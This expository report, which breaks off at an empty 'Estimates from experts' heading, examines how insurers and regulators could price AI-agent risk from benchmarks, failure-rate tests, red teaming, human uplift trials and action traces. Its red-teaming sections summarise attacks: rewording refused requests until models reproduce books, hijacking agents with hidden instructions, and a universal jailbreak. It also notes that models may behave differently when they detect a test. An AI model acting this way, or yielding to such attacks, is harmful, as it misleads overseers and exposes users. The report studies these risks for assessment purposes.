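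*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined dozens of models' scores on standard ability tests into a single measure of general capability, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed it. A developer could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety.

Whether this matters depends on the reward. If more capable models make fewer costly mistakes, an insurer can fairly charge their users less, since actuarial standards accept a correlation with cost. But a government that subsidises safety research would be paying for improvements that developers would have made anyway. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues for such subsidies but treats the difficulty of telling safety work from capability work as the most serious objection to them. Arbel responds by proposing attestation and audits, and by pointing out that developers already have every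 reason to spend on capability.

Some tests seem to measure something other than general ability. On AILuminate, Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, got a better grade than GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 got the same grade with eight billion parameters as with 405 billion. Jackson and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably predict how well a model did on AA-Omniscience. The larger Llama model did better on that test than newer models that beat it at most other tasks.

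The makers of AILuminate have also looked for ways their own work might mislead. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) catalogues such faults and grew out of problems with AILuminate's predecessor. An early version of the catalogue, which Ghosh and colleagues applied to AILuminate, lists remedies that MLCommons had not adopted, including searching the web for copies of the prompts and stating prominently that the prompts cover only a small part of what users might ask.

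### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), also measures how consistently it is right. The questions are meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results, they estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

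A few errors can make the two measures differ widely. If a model gets a question right on five tries out of six, its single-try score is 83%. There are 15 ways to pick four of those six tries, and only five of them leave out the failed try, so its score for getting all four tries right is 33%.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
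| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The first column is usually more useful to an insurer, because expected loss depends on how many individual answers are wrong. Opus 5.5's error rate of 8.8% is four times Astra's 2.2%, although their scores of 91% and 98% look similar. The second column matters when one error ruins the whole job, such as when an agent has to get 16 steps right in a row.

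Opus 5.5's errors cluster on particular questions. If each of its answers had an independent 8.8% chance of being wrong, it would get all 16 right in only 23% of families, but it did so in 63%. Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. Shared failures could lead to correlated losses, so an insurer that spread its cover across the customers of rival developers might be less diversified than it thought.

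The exact error rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, about the same as Opus 5.5. The second and third models scored 86.9% and 85.8% on the stricter measure, with margins of error of more than five points either way, so their ranking gives an insurer no good reason to treat their users differently.

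### How quickly a score expires

An insurance policy usually lasts a year, and AI agents can improve a lot in that time. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year. A retailer that keeps upgrading its agent may by the end of the year be trusting it with work that no test at the start included.

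Tests become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis's index of general ability consisted of ten tests. By late 2026, none of them remained in the index unchanged, and the firm classed nine as legacy tests. Every question in *Humanity's First Exam* is one that at least one model got wrong between May and July 2026. Kelly and colleagues later tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after that period, and the best of them answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly.

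A test can also turn out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified was once a standard measure of how well models write software. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

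Even a sound score applies only to the system that was tested. Under MLCommons' rules, any change that affects how a chatbot produces its answers, including new standing instructions, creates a different system. The settings can matter as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 67.6% of families at its highest effort setting but in only 35.3% at low effort, which a retailer might well choose to save money.

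The company that hosts a model can also change the model's behaviour, by compressing it to save money or by introducing faults. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 hosted versions of six downloadable models with copies the firm ran itself, and 24 of the hosted versions scored measurably worse. Detecting such differences requires repeating the questions. The average margin of error on the firm's test of long documents fell from ±4.7 points to ±2.6 after it increased the repeats per question from 10 to 25, corrected two answer keys and updated its grader.

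As small downloadable models become safer, AILuminate's reference rate should fall, so a system's grade could drop from Good to Fair even if it gives no more harmful answers than before. This may suit a regulator that wants standards to rise over time, but it would confuse a retailer whose insurance premium went up as a result.

### Once a grade is worth money

Developers would have a stronger incentive to cheat on a benchmark if its grades affected insurance premiums. The travel agency in the previous section could gain $90,000 a year by training its agent on likely test questions, and a developer whose grade lowered the premiums of thousands of customers would have far more at stake. MLCommons thinks that developers have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat on AILuminate, which is plausible while a good grade brings only publicity.

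MLCommons has some defences. It does not tell developers which official prompts their systems failed, and it can permanently ban a system that breaks its rules. An advantage of a ban over a fixed fine is that the developer loses more as the grade becomes more valuable. The practice test is a weak point because its prompts come from the same pool as the secret ones. MLCommons advises developers not to train on the practice prompts, but it relies partly on developers' own declarations to check that they follow its rules.

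Developers can also avoid a bad grade by keeping their systems out of the benchmark. Alongside its French results, MLCommons lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results. If insurers charged the average rate for ungraded systems, developers that expected a poor grade would have good reason to keep theirs out. Charging as much for ungraded systems as for those graded Poor would remove that reason.

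### One score for many customers

According to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. An insurer that covered a thousand retailers might therefore have only a handful of different benchmark scores. Two retailers that use the same model have the same score, even if only one of them pays staff to approve refund promises. An insurer that based premiums on the score would give that retailer no discount for the staff check, which costs $40,000 and prevents $72,000 of harm.

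The insurer could use the score to reward the retailer for switching to a better model, but it would have to guess how large the reward should be. Suppose the retailer replaced Opus 5.5 with Astra, which made a quarter as many errors on *Humanity's First Exam*. If false refund promises fell in the same proportion, the retailer's expected loss from them would fall from $120,000 a year to $30,000. But 73% of the wrong answers on that exam came from misreading pictures, and the retailer's customers mostly type. The exam also has no bearing on the $200,000 expected loss from a leak of the customer database.

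Benchmarks are more useful for deciding whom to examine closely. MLCommons says its tests have only negative predictive power, meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one does not rule weaknesses out. An insurer could therefore refuse to cover agents built on models with a Poor grade, or require an output filter first. It could then spend its testing budget on the remaining agents, using tasks from each retailer's own business.

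## Tests of a particular system: failure rates, red teaming and trials with people

To distinguish between two retailers that use the same model, an insurer has to test their agents. Trout and colleagues recommend performance evaluations, which estimate how often an agent fails in its normal work, and red teaming, which shows how badly it can fail. Randomised trials with people show what a system enables them to do or how it harms them.

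### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose that a tester holds 300 simulated conversations with the retailer's agent and sees no false refund promise. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If a system's failure rate is 1%, the chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without a failure is about 5%, and at higher failure rates the chance is lower still. After such a result, statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any large number of trials without a failure, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

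| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 150 million | 1 in 50 million | 0.02 |

The retailer's agent makes a false promise once in 10,000 conversations, so it would pass the 300-conversation test 97% of the time. An agent that failed ten times as often would still pass 74% of the time. A larger test is also more likely to include a failure, which increases the number of conversations needed. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester needs 300,000 conversations if none fails, but about 474,000 if one does.

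The last row of the table shows the rate at which somebody tricks the agent into releasing the customer database. If a simulated conversation costs one cent (an invented price), 30,000 of them cost $300. But 150 million would cost $1.5 million, more than seven times the $200,000 a year that the retailer expects to lose from leaks. The retailer would take 75 years to have that many real conversations.

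An estimate based on only a few failures is still imprecise. If the tester holds 30,000 conversations and sees three false promises, the number expected at the true rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400. The expected loss from false promises could then be anywhere from $25,000 to $350,000 a year. Ranking two retailers takes even more conversations. If one agent fails once in 10,000 conversations and another once in 20,000, the insurer needs about 470,000 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

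These calculations assume that each conversation is an independent trial. If the tester wrote only 30 scripts and ran each ten times, and the agent either always or never fails on a given script, the 300 conversations amount to only 30 trials. The upper bound is then nearly 10% rather than 1%.

The calculations also assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, which is harder to ensure. Suppose the agent makes false promises only to customers who ask for an exception to the rules. These customers account for 5% of real conversations, and the agent fails in one in 500 of those conversations, which gives the overall rate of 1 in 10,000. If only 1% of the test conversations include such a request, the test will show a rate of about 1 in 50,000, however many conversations the tester holds.

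A tester who knows where failures occur can run fewer tests by concentrating on those cases. If 1,500 conversations with customers seeking exceptions pass without a failure, they bound the failure rate for that group at 1 in 500 and the overall rate at 1 in 10,000. This takes a twentieth as many conversations as testing across all customers, but the overall bound holds only if the agent is safe with everyone else. Test conversations should also be as long as real ones, since Trout and colleagues warn that a refusal that holds on the first prompt often weakens by the tenth.

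A performance evaluation is very useful to an insurer because it produces a failure rate, which the insurer can use directly to calculate expected loss. It is less useful for comparing firms. If each retailer writes its own test, the one with the easiest customers or the easiest test gets the lowest rate. An insurer could prevent this by drawing the test cases from each retailer's logs, but the retailer would have to give it access to customers' conversations. Trout and colleagues suggest meaningfully lower premiums for firms that allow deeper access.

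Because systems change, some certification standards already require technical tests every quarter. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a reward based on the score could be for good behaviour that customers never see.

### Red teaming and the effort behind an attack

Ordinary conversations will almost never produce a database leak, so a tester who wants to study one has to cause it. Suppose a red team spends a week on the retailer's agent and gets it to release 5,000 customers' records. The retailer now knows that a leak is possible and roughly what one of that size would cost, but not how often criminals will try to cause one.

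Trout and colleagues expect red teaming to identify the upper end of the losses a system could cause, but a successful attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. A better team might have taken the whole database. Restricting what the agent can do sets a firmer limit. Trout and colleagues cite a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three risky things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can see the customer database would therefore be unable to send the data out. It would also be unable to reply to customers, so a retailer would have to give its customer-service agent much narrower access to data instead.

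Researchers usually summarise red teaming as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This rate depends heavily on the attacker, unlike the failure rate from a performance evaluation. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight AI models as attackers against two versions of Llama 3.1. Its margins of error imply about 1,500 attempts for each pairing. Against the larger version, the weakest attacker succeeded 1.7% of the time (95% interval 1.1% to 2.5%) and the strongest 13.0% (11.4% to 14.8%). Six attackers succeeded less often against the larger version than against the smaller one, while the other two, including the strongest, succeeded more often. Which version an insurer judged safer could therefore depend on the attacker it used.

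The number of attempts matters as well. If an attack works with probability *q* on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

An attack that works once in a thousand tries has a success rate of 0.1% in a test that tries it once. Somebody who tries it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and after 5,000 tries, which software can make overnight, the chance is 99%.

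In *Extracting books from production language models*, a study of copyright, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to make four leading commercial models of 2025 reproduce books from their training data. They gave each model the opening words of a book and told it to continue exactly as in the original. If it refused, they randomly reworded the request until it complied, then kept asking for more. In single runs with the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% of the text almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

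Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request. Claude needed 258 altered versions of the request, and GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 and then stopped at the end of the first chapter. Claude did worst when judged by the most text anyone could extract, but Gemini and Grok did worse than Claude when judged by what a user could get just by asking. A publisher suing over what ordinary customers see would rank these models differently from an insurer worried about a determined infringer.

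Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model, looking for those that extracted the most text, and do not claim to have ranked the models' overall risk. Most of their experiments with eleven books still in copyright recovered at most 10% of the text. The range from 4% to 96% among competing products still suggests that safeguards against copying varied a great deal, so an insurer covering copyright claims would have good reason to run its own test.

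Attack success rates also depend on what the grader counts as a success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models to eight automatic graders. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. With one grader, Llama 2 had the higher rate (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With another, Llama 3 had the higher rate (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2). A human reader, one of the researchers, found little difference between the models.

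Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. The grader that was hardest on Llama 3 counted many of its refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs. Graders also disagreed about what counts as harm. One response to a request for fake news was an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, which two graders flagged as violent and two others treated as parody. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

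The graders did agree about large differences. When the researchers switched to an attack that disables a model's ability to refuse, all eight recorded success rates 58 to 91 percentage points higher. Red teaming can therefore distinguish a well-defended system from a badly defended one, but a discount based on a gap of two or three points would often reflect only the choice of grader.

When an insurer compares firms, the effort an attack took may be more useful than the percentage of attacks that succeeded. If every firm faces equally skilled testers, a result such as "two testers got in after 40 hours" gives the insurer some idea of which criminals could do the same. These tests are also the easiest to game. A retailer that picks its own red team has a reason to pick a weak one, and a retailer that knows the attacks in advance can block only those. The insurer can avoid both problems by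 choosing the team and keeping its methods secret.

### Trials with people

How much harm or good an AI system's answers do depends partly on the people using them, who may be unable to use a dangerous answer or may misread a correct one. Randomised trials can measure both harm and good because they observe what people do. These trials give the system to some participants at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and a large enough difference in their results can be attributed to the system.

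Most of the debate about these trials concerns misuse. Researchers call the effect they are looking for "uplift", meaning an increase in what people can do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because it doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity the study estimates, or whether the effect is positive or negative.

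Three trials published in 2026 had very different results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other had leading AI models as well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with biology problems that people could solve at a computer. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had participants attempt three simulated cyberattacks with or without AI.

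| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Effect of access to AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Finishing the core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely (5.2% against 6.6%) | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based problems | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, from novices to technical users | Completing the easiest cyberattack | 18 points higher for novices, 5 for technical users | Not given in the summary; effects on completion generally not significant |

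The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a large benefit from AI. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four of them with AI, and the interval for AI's effect on completion runs from a reduction of three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. The trial had 77 and 76 people in its two groups, but it would have needed about 350 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 6% to 12%. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

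The computer-based trial found a clear effect, but on tasks where models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The trial's assignment of participants was also only partly random, since ten of them alternated between having AI and not having it. The two biology trials are compatible if AI is good at answering questions about laboratory work but less good at helping a beginner do it.

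In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the laboratory participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that the AI models had often given wrong advice, so inexperience with laboratory work was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 29 of them used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

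The cyberattack trial went out of date even faster. In that trial, published on 28 May 2026, nearly all the human participants failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the same team, reported that an AI agent, Claude Code, had completed all the challenges, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts required no real knowledge of hacking. A regulator that had used the trial to classify these models as low-risk would have had to reverse its decision within a month.

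One response is to run trials more often. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* proposes a regular series, ideally every six months, and identifies the main obstacle as a shortage of skilled staff, more than cost. Another response is to also test the AI working by itself. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial that does this for penetration testing, the authorised hacking of a system to find its weaknesses. The trial assigns 40 people to work on a target for eight hours, either with or without AI, and gives the same AI eight hours to work on that target alone.

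### Using a trial to compare systems

Comparing people with and without AI shows whether a system adds to a risk, but insurers and certifiers often want to know which of two systems adds more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The task was harmless, but the same design could be used to compare how useful two models are to criminals.

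One developer used a comparison of this kind when assessing whether a release was safe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well an early version of the Beam model and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Plans made with Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The developer treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several.

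That caution was right, because small trials are poor evidence of safety. If a certificate required only that a trial find no significant uplift, a developer could earn it most easily by recruiting very few people. A better rule would limit the upper end of the interval, as the calculation for clean runs does. The interval from the laboratory trial ended at 2.62, so it would pass if the rule required ruling out a threefold increase. To rule out a doubling, the developer would need a larger trial or a better result.

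Many existing trials would have difficulty meeting such a rule. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including a laboratory pilot with ten people and a trial that measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. That trial's statistics were only descriptive, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

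For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials and discussed 16 studies with them. The median study had 110 participants. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies at all, because of security or commercial concerns. If developers can also keep unwelcome results private, the published trials will make their systems look safer than they are.

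The interviewees said that trials need a fixed treatment, but the technology keeps changing. Halfway through the computer-based biology trial, a new model came out and the researchers gave it to participants. It is also hard to keep AI away from a control group. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI tools occasionally, though excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

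Trials also differ in whether they test a model or a product. The laboratory trial used models without their safety classifiers, which shows what a criminal could do after bypassing them. In the cyberattack trial, half of the participants with AI had requests refused. An insurer covering the developer of a finished product needs evidence from tests with the safeguards in place, while a regulator deciding whether to allow the release of a downloadable model needs evidence from tests without them, because anyone can remove that model's safeguards.

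Even a precise test result is hard to convert into an estimate of financial loss. If access to a model makes an attacker 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the increase in expected loss depends on how many people will attempt an attack, how many would have succeeded without the model and how much a successful attack would cost.

The calculation is easier when the people at risk are a firm's own customers. The online retailer could randomly assign customers to its agent or to human staff and count the false refund promises each makes. If staff handled the same conversations as the agent and made one false promise in every 15,000 (an invented figure), they would make about 133 a year. The agent makes 200, so using AI would add only about 67. A regulator needs to know this difference before it discourages the use of agents, because the work would go back to staff. But even if the retailer split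 all two million of a year's conversations equally between agent and staff, it would have only about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference.

### Government testing programmes

Governments can pay for tests that are too expensive for an insurer, and they can get access that developers would not give to a competitor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, launched a programme in 2024 called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. It combines model testing, red teaming and field testing with ordinary users, and its pilot used everyday applications such as a meal planner.

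NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests leading models. In January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it published tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Somebody could steal the online retailer's customer database this way. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but the strongest new attack, which red teamers designed for the model being tested, succeeded 81% of the time. A certificate based on the existing attacks would have greatly overstated the agent's security. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

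Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does similar work and commissioned the cyberattack trial, has also run its own laboratory studies. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute reported that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. It also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These results are more worrying than those of the eight-week trial, but writing a workable protocol is different from carrying out the whole sequence.

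AISI's red teamers also examined the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that they found a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. An insurer reading the result would know that an earlier version had failed, but not how safe the version on sale was.

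The software for running tests is closer to a common standard than the tests themselves. AISI developed Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, and Zhang and colleagues used it to score AI models in their biology study. Shared software makes it easier for one laboratory to rerun another's test, but it doesn't determine which tasks to include, how long attackers should have or what counts as harm.

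Trials with people are further behind. Aguirre and colleagues call for standard measures of uplift in cyberattacks. Paskov and colleagues collected remedies that include shared libraries of tasks, agreed rules for control groups and fixed versions of models. AISI's *AI and the future of work* describes reusable tasks that AISI has begun to build for trials of how much AI increases workers' productivity. The tasks are based on an American classification of occupations. A similar set for customer service, with refund requests and attempts to steal data, would let an insurer test two retailers' agents on the same tasks.

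## Risk models: turning test results into expected losses

A risk model estimates a loss in money by combining a test result with other information, including how much is at stake, how busy the agent is, and who could make a claim. Two retailers' agents could each make one false refund promise in 10,000 conversations, but the retailers would still be very different risks if one sold $40 phone cases and the other sold $4,000 sofas. The type of failure also matters. A customer misled by the agent can claim against the retailer, but if the agent wipes the retailer's own stock records, there is nobody to make a claim, and a policy that covers only liability will pay nothing.

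*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) presents an early model of this kind for software that diagnoses Covid-19. The model multiplies the number of patients by the expected loss from ordinary errors plus an allowance for the software's unpredictability. A false positive costs a fifth of the patient's output during isolation, or $500 for ten days at $250 a day (invented figures). In its early work on generative AI, the reinsurer Munich Re similarly priced cover from a measured rate of hallucination.

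Multiplying the error rate by the average cost of an error works well for a system that repeats one narrow task, because errors of the same type cost roughly the same. It works less well for an agent that can answer a question, refund a payment or delete a database, because the costs of its errors vary much more.

### The pricing formula, term by term

The formula that Trout and colleagues propose for AI agents multiplies six factors:

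premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

The first three factors give the expected loss, and the online retailer's $400,000 premium assumed that the other three were all equal to 1.

| Factor | What an insurer can use today | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: the cost of a failure | Costs of similar losses without AI, such as data breaches; red teaming for the worst cases | Dollar costs in public AI incident databases, which rarely if ever include them |
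| Probability: failures per use | Performance evaluations | Claim frequencies for AI agents |
| Exposure: the amount of use | The firm's revenue or size | Direct counts of use, which model providers could supply |
| System: design and safeguards | Judgement about which safeguards work | The effect of each safeguard on claims |
| Sector | Judgement, such as that errors cost more in finance than in stock control | AI losses by sector |
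| Accumulation: correlated losses | Exclusions and low policy limits | Models of how one fault would spread |

An insurer can therefore roughly estimate the first three factors, but has to guess the others. Trout and colleagues use other industries to suggest how much safeguards might be worth. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Nobody has enough claims data to say whether similar discounts would be right for AI agents.

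The factors also overlap. If the retailer has staff approve refund promises, and the tester leaves this check in place, the measured loss from false promises falls from $120,000 to $48,000. An insurer that then took off another 25% for the staff check would reward the same precaution twice. The system factor should cover only safeguards that the test could not measure, such as a limit on how many customer records a thief could reach.

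Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when failures are more common where more money is at stake. Suppose that 1.8 million of the retailer's two million conversations concern small orders, where a false promise costs the customer $150, and the other 200,000 concern large orders, where it costs $900. If 120 of the year's 200 false promises involve large orders, the total loss is

80 × $150 + 120 × $900 = $120,000.

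An insurer that knew only the overall failure rate and the mix of orders would assume an average loss of $225 and a total of $45,000. To avoid this mistake, it needs to know which failures happened in which conversations.

### Pricing an agent by what it does

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a method that keeps this information together. They use an agent's trace, a log of its messages and tool use, to price one job that the agent does for one customer. The method has four steps.

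First, a program sorts every action into a class, such as reading, writing, running code, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so that a customer or claims adjuster can check the result.

Second, the program scores each action. It rates the action's irreversibility from 0 for reading a file to 1 for deleting something permanently. Editing a file whose earlier versions are saved rates 0.1, and sending an email rates 0.8. The program multiplies this rating by a weighted sum of four other scores: the action's reach, the agent's uncertainty, the action's place in the job, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. An action that is easy to undo therefore gets a low score even if it affects thousands of records.

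Third, the program combines the scores into a single number for the job, *R*. The average score counts for 60% of *R* and the average of the worst fifth of actions for 40%. By default, it converts *R* into the probability of a claim with the formula

1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*)).

Fourth, it multiplies this probability by the loss the policy would cover, given the customer's assets, the deductible and the policy limit. It reduces the result if the customer has agreed to bear part of each loss or if the log would be weak evidence.

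In a worked example, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then rewrites the records in a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions only read or test things, so they score 0. Editing the program scores 0.08, and rewriting the database without a trial run scores 0.62. These scores give an *R* of 0.29 and a 22% probability of a claim. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium adds 5% of that amount, 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and $50 for administration, for a total of $12,324.

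Few companies would pay $12,324 to insure one job with $29,200 at stake. Having an engineer review the change first would cost only $80 in Xu and colleagues' model. Their method can therefore also stop the agent and call for a review when the probability of a claim exceeds 15% and the next action is hard to reverse. In the example, this would happen just before the agent rewrote the database.

However, the result depends heavily on small choices. The example counts only the worst of ten actions as the worst fifth, although a fifth of ten is two. Averaging the two worst scores would lower the probability of a claim from 22% to 13%. This is below the threshold, so the agent would have rewritten the database without a review.

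### How well the trace method works

Xu and colleagues first tested their method on 25,000 simulated jobs. A flat premium for every customer using the same model differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per job, compared with $569 for the trace-based premium. Under the flat premium, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per job, while financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little. A further simulation showed adverse selection, as the overcharged customers left and the flat premium rose towards the cost of insuring the riskiest customers.

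These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The simulator gave each job a hidden failure rate and generated the trace from that rate, with a little random noise. A real log may contain much less information about the risk. Xu and colleagues tested how well their scores predicted whether an agent would fail its task, using 5,000 real traces from coding agents. Given one failed job and one successful job, their best version ranked the failed job as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking based on *R* alone, which determines the probability of a claim in the worked example, was correct only 55% of the time.

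They also had an expert check 300 loss labels that were already filled in. The expert accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests the rules are reasonable, but fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not confirm the dollar amounts.

The paper's most promising result concerns preventing losses. On 1,000 real coding traces, using the method to decide when to call for a review reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to $3,069, with reviews in 18.8% of jobs. A simpler rule that intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool did so more often (25.7%) and left a larger average loss ($5,018). More accurate premiums alone did not reduce these losses, because they only changed who paid.

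But nobody reviewed these jobs while the agents were doing them, so the calculation assumed that a review would remove a fixed share of the expected loss. The losses came from the researchers' rules, not from claims an insurer had paid. Xu and colleagues compared the scale of their figures with 31 public losses, including Jake Moffatt's award against Air Canada, but most of these did not involve AI agents. If the rules overstate the cost of deleting a file, both the premium and the loss used to judge it will be too high, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

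Xu and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence about which pricing methods work better, not as premiums an insurer could charge. A proper test would set premiums from traces in advance and compare them with the claims that followed. Until someone does this, an insurer should give trace-based estimates a low credibility weight. The insurer can use the method to trigger reviews before then, because an unnecessary review costs $80, while a premium that is wrong by thousands of dollars could drive away a customer or fail to cover claims.

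### Why the agent needs a defined role

Xu and colleagues also argue that insurers can use this method only for agents with a defined role, meaning a set type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable jobs. Traces are useful only if they reveal real differences in expected cost between customers who use the same product. An insurer has to estimate these differences from past jobs, and its estimates contain errors. Trace-based pricing is sure to beat a flat premium only when the variance of the differences, Δ, is larger than the effect of those errors.

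The number of past jobs this takes is roughly proportional to

*d* × B⁴ ÷ Δ²,

where *d* is the number of features that describe a trace and B is the largest possible loss. (The full result has another term for the size of the features, and it ignores slowly growing factors.) A role limits *d*, because *d* can be no larger than the number of features recorded for each action times the maximum number of actions. With nine features and a maximum of 50 actions, *d* is at most 450.

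Suppose that 10,000 past jobs are enough for this agent. If its owner lets it take twice as many actions, the insurer may need 20,000. If the differences between customers have half the variance, it needs 40,000, and if the largest possible loss doubles while Δ stays the same, it needs 160,000. An agent that can use any tool for any purpose has no upper limit on *d*, so the formula cannot give a sufficient number of past jobs.

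It may still be possible to price a general-purpose agent. The formula gives a number of jobs that is sufficient under certain assumptions, including that jobs are independent, and another method might need fewer. Xu and colleagues accept that an insurer could compress the traces into fewer features, but they object that nobody could then verify why a job had been placed in a particular risk group, or tell the customer which activities the premium covered.

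This gives the online retailer a practical reason to restrict its agent to orders and refunds. The restriction reduces the damage the agent can do and makes its record easier to compare with those of other retailers' agents. An insurer could reasonably refuse a trace-based discount to a firm that keeps expanding its agent's role, because last year's record would be for a different job.

### Estimates from experts

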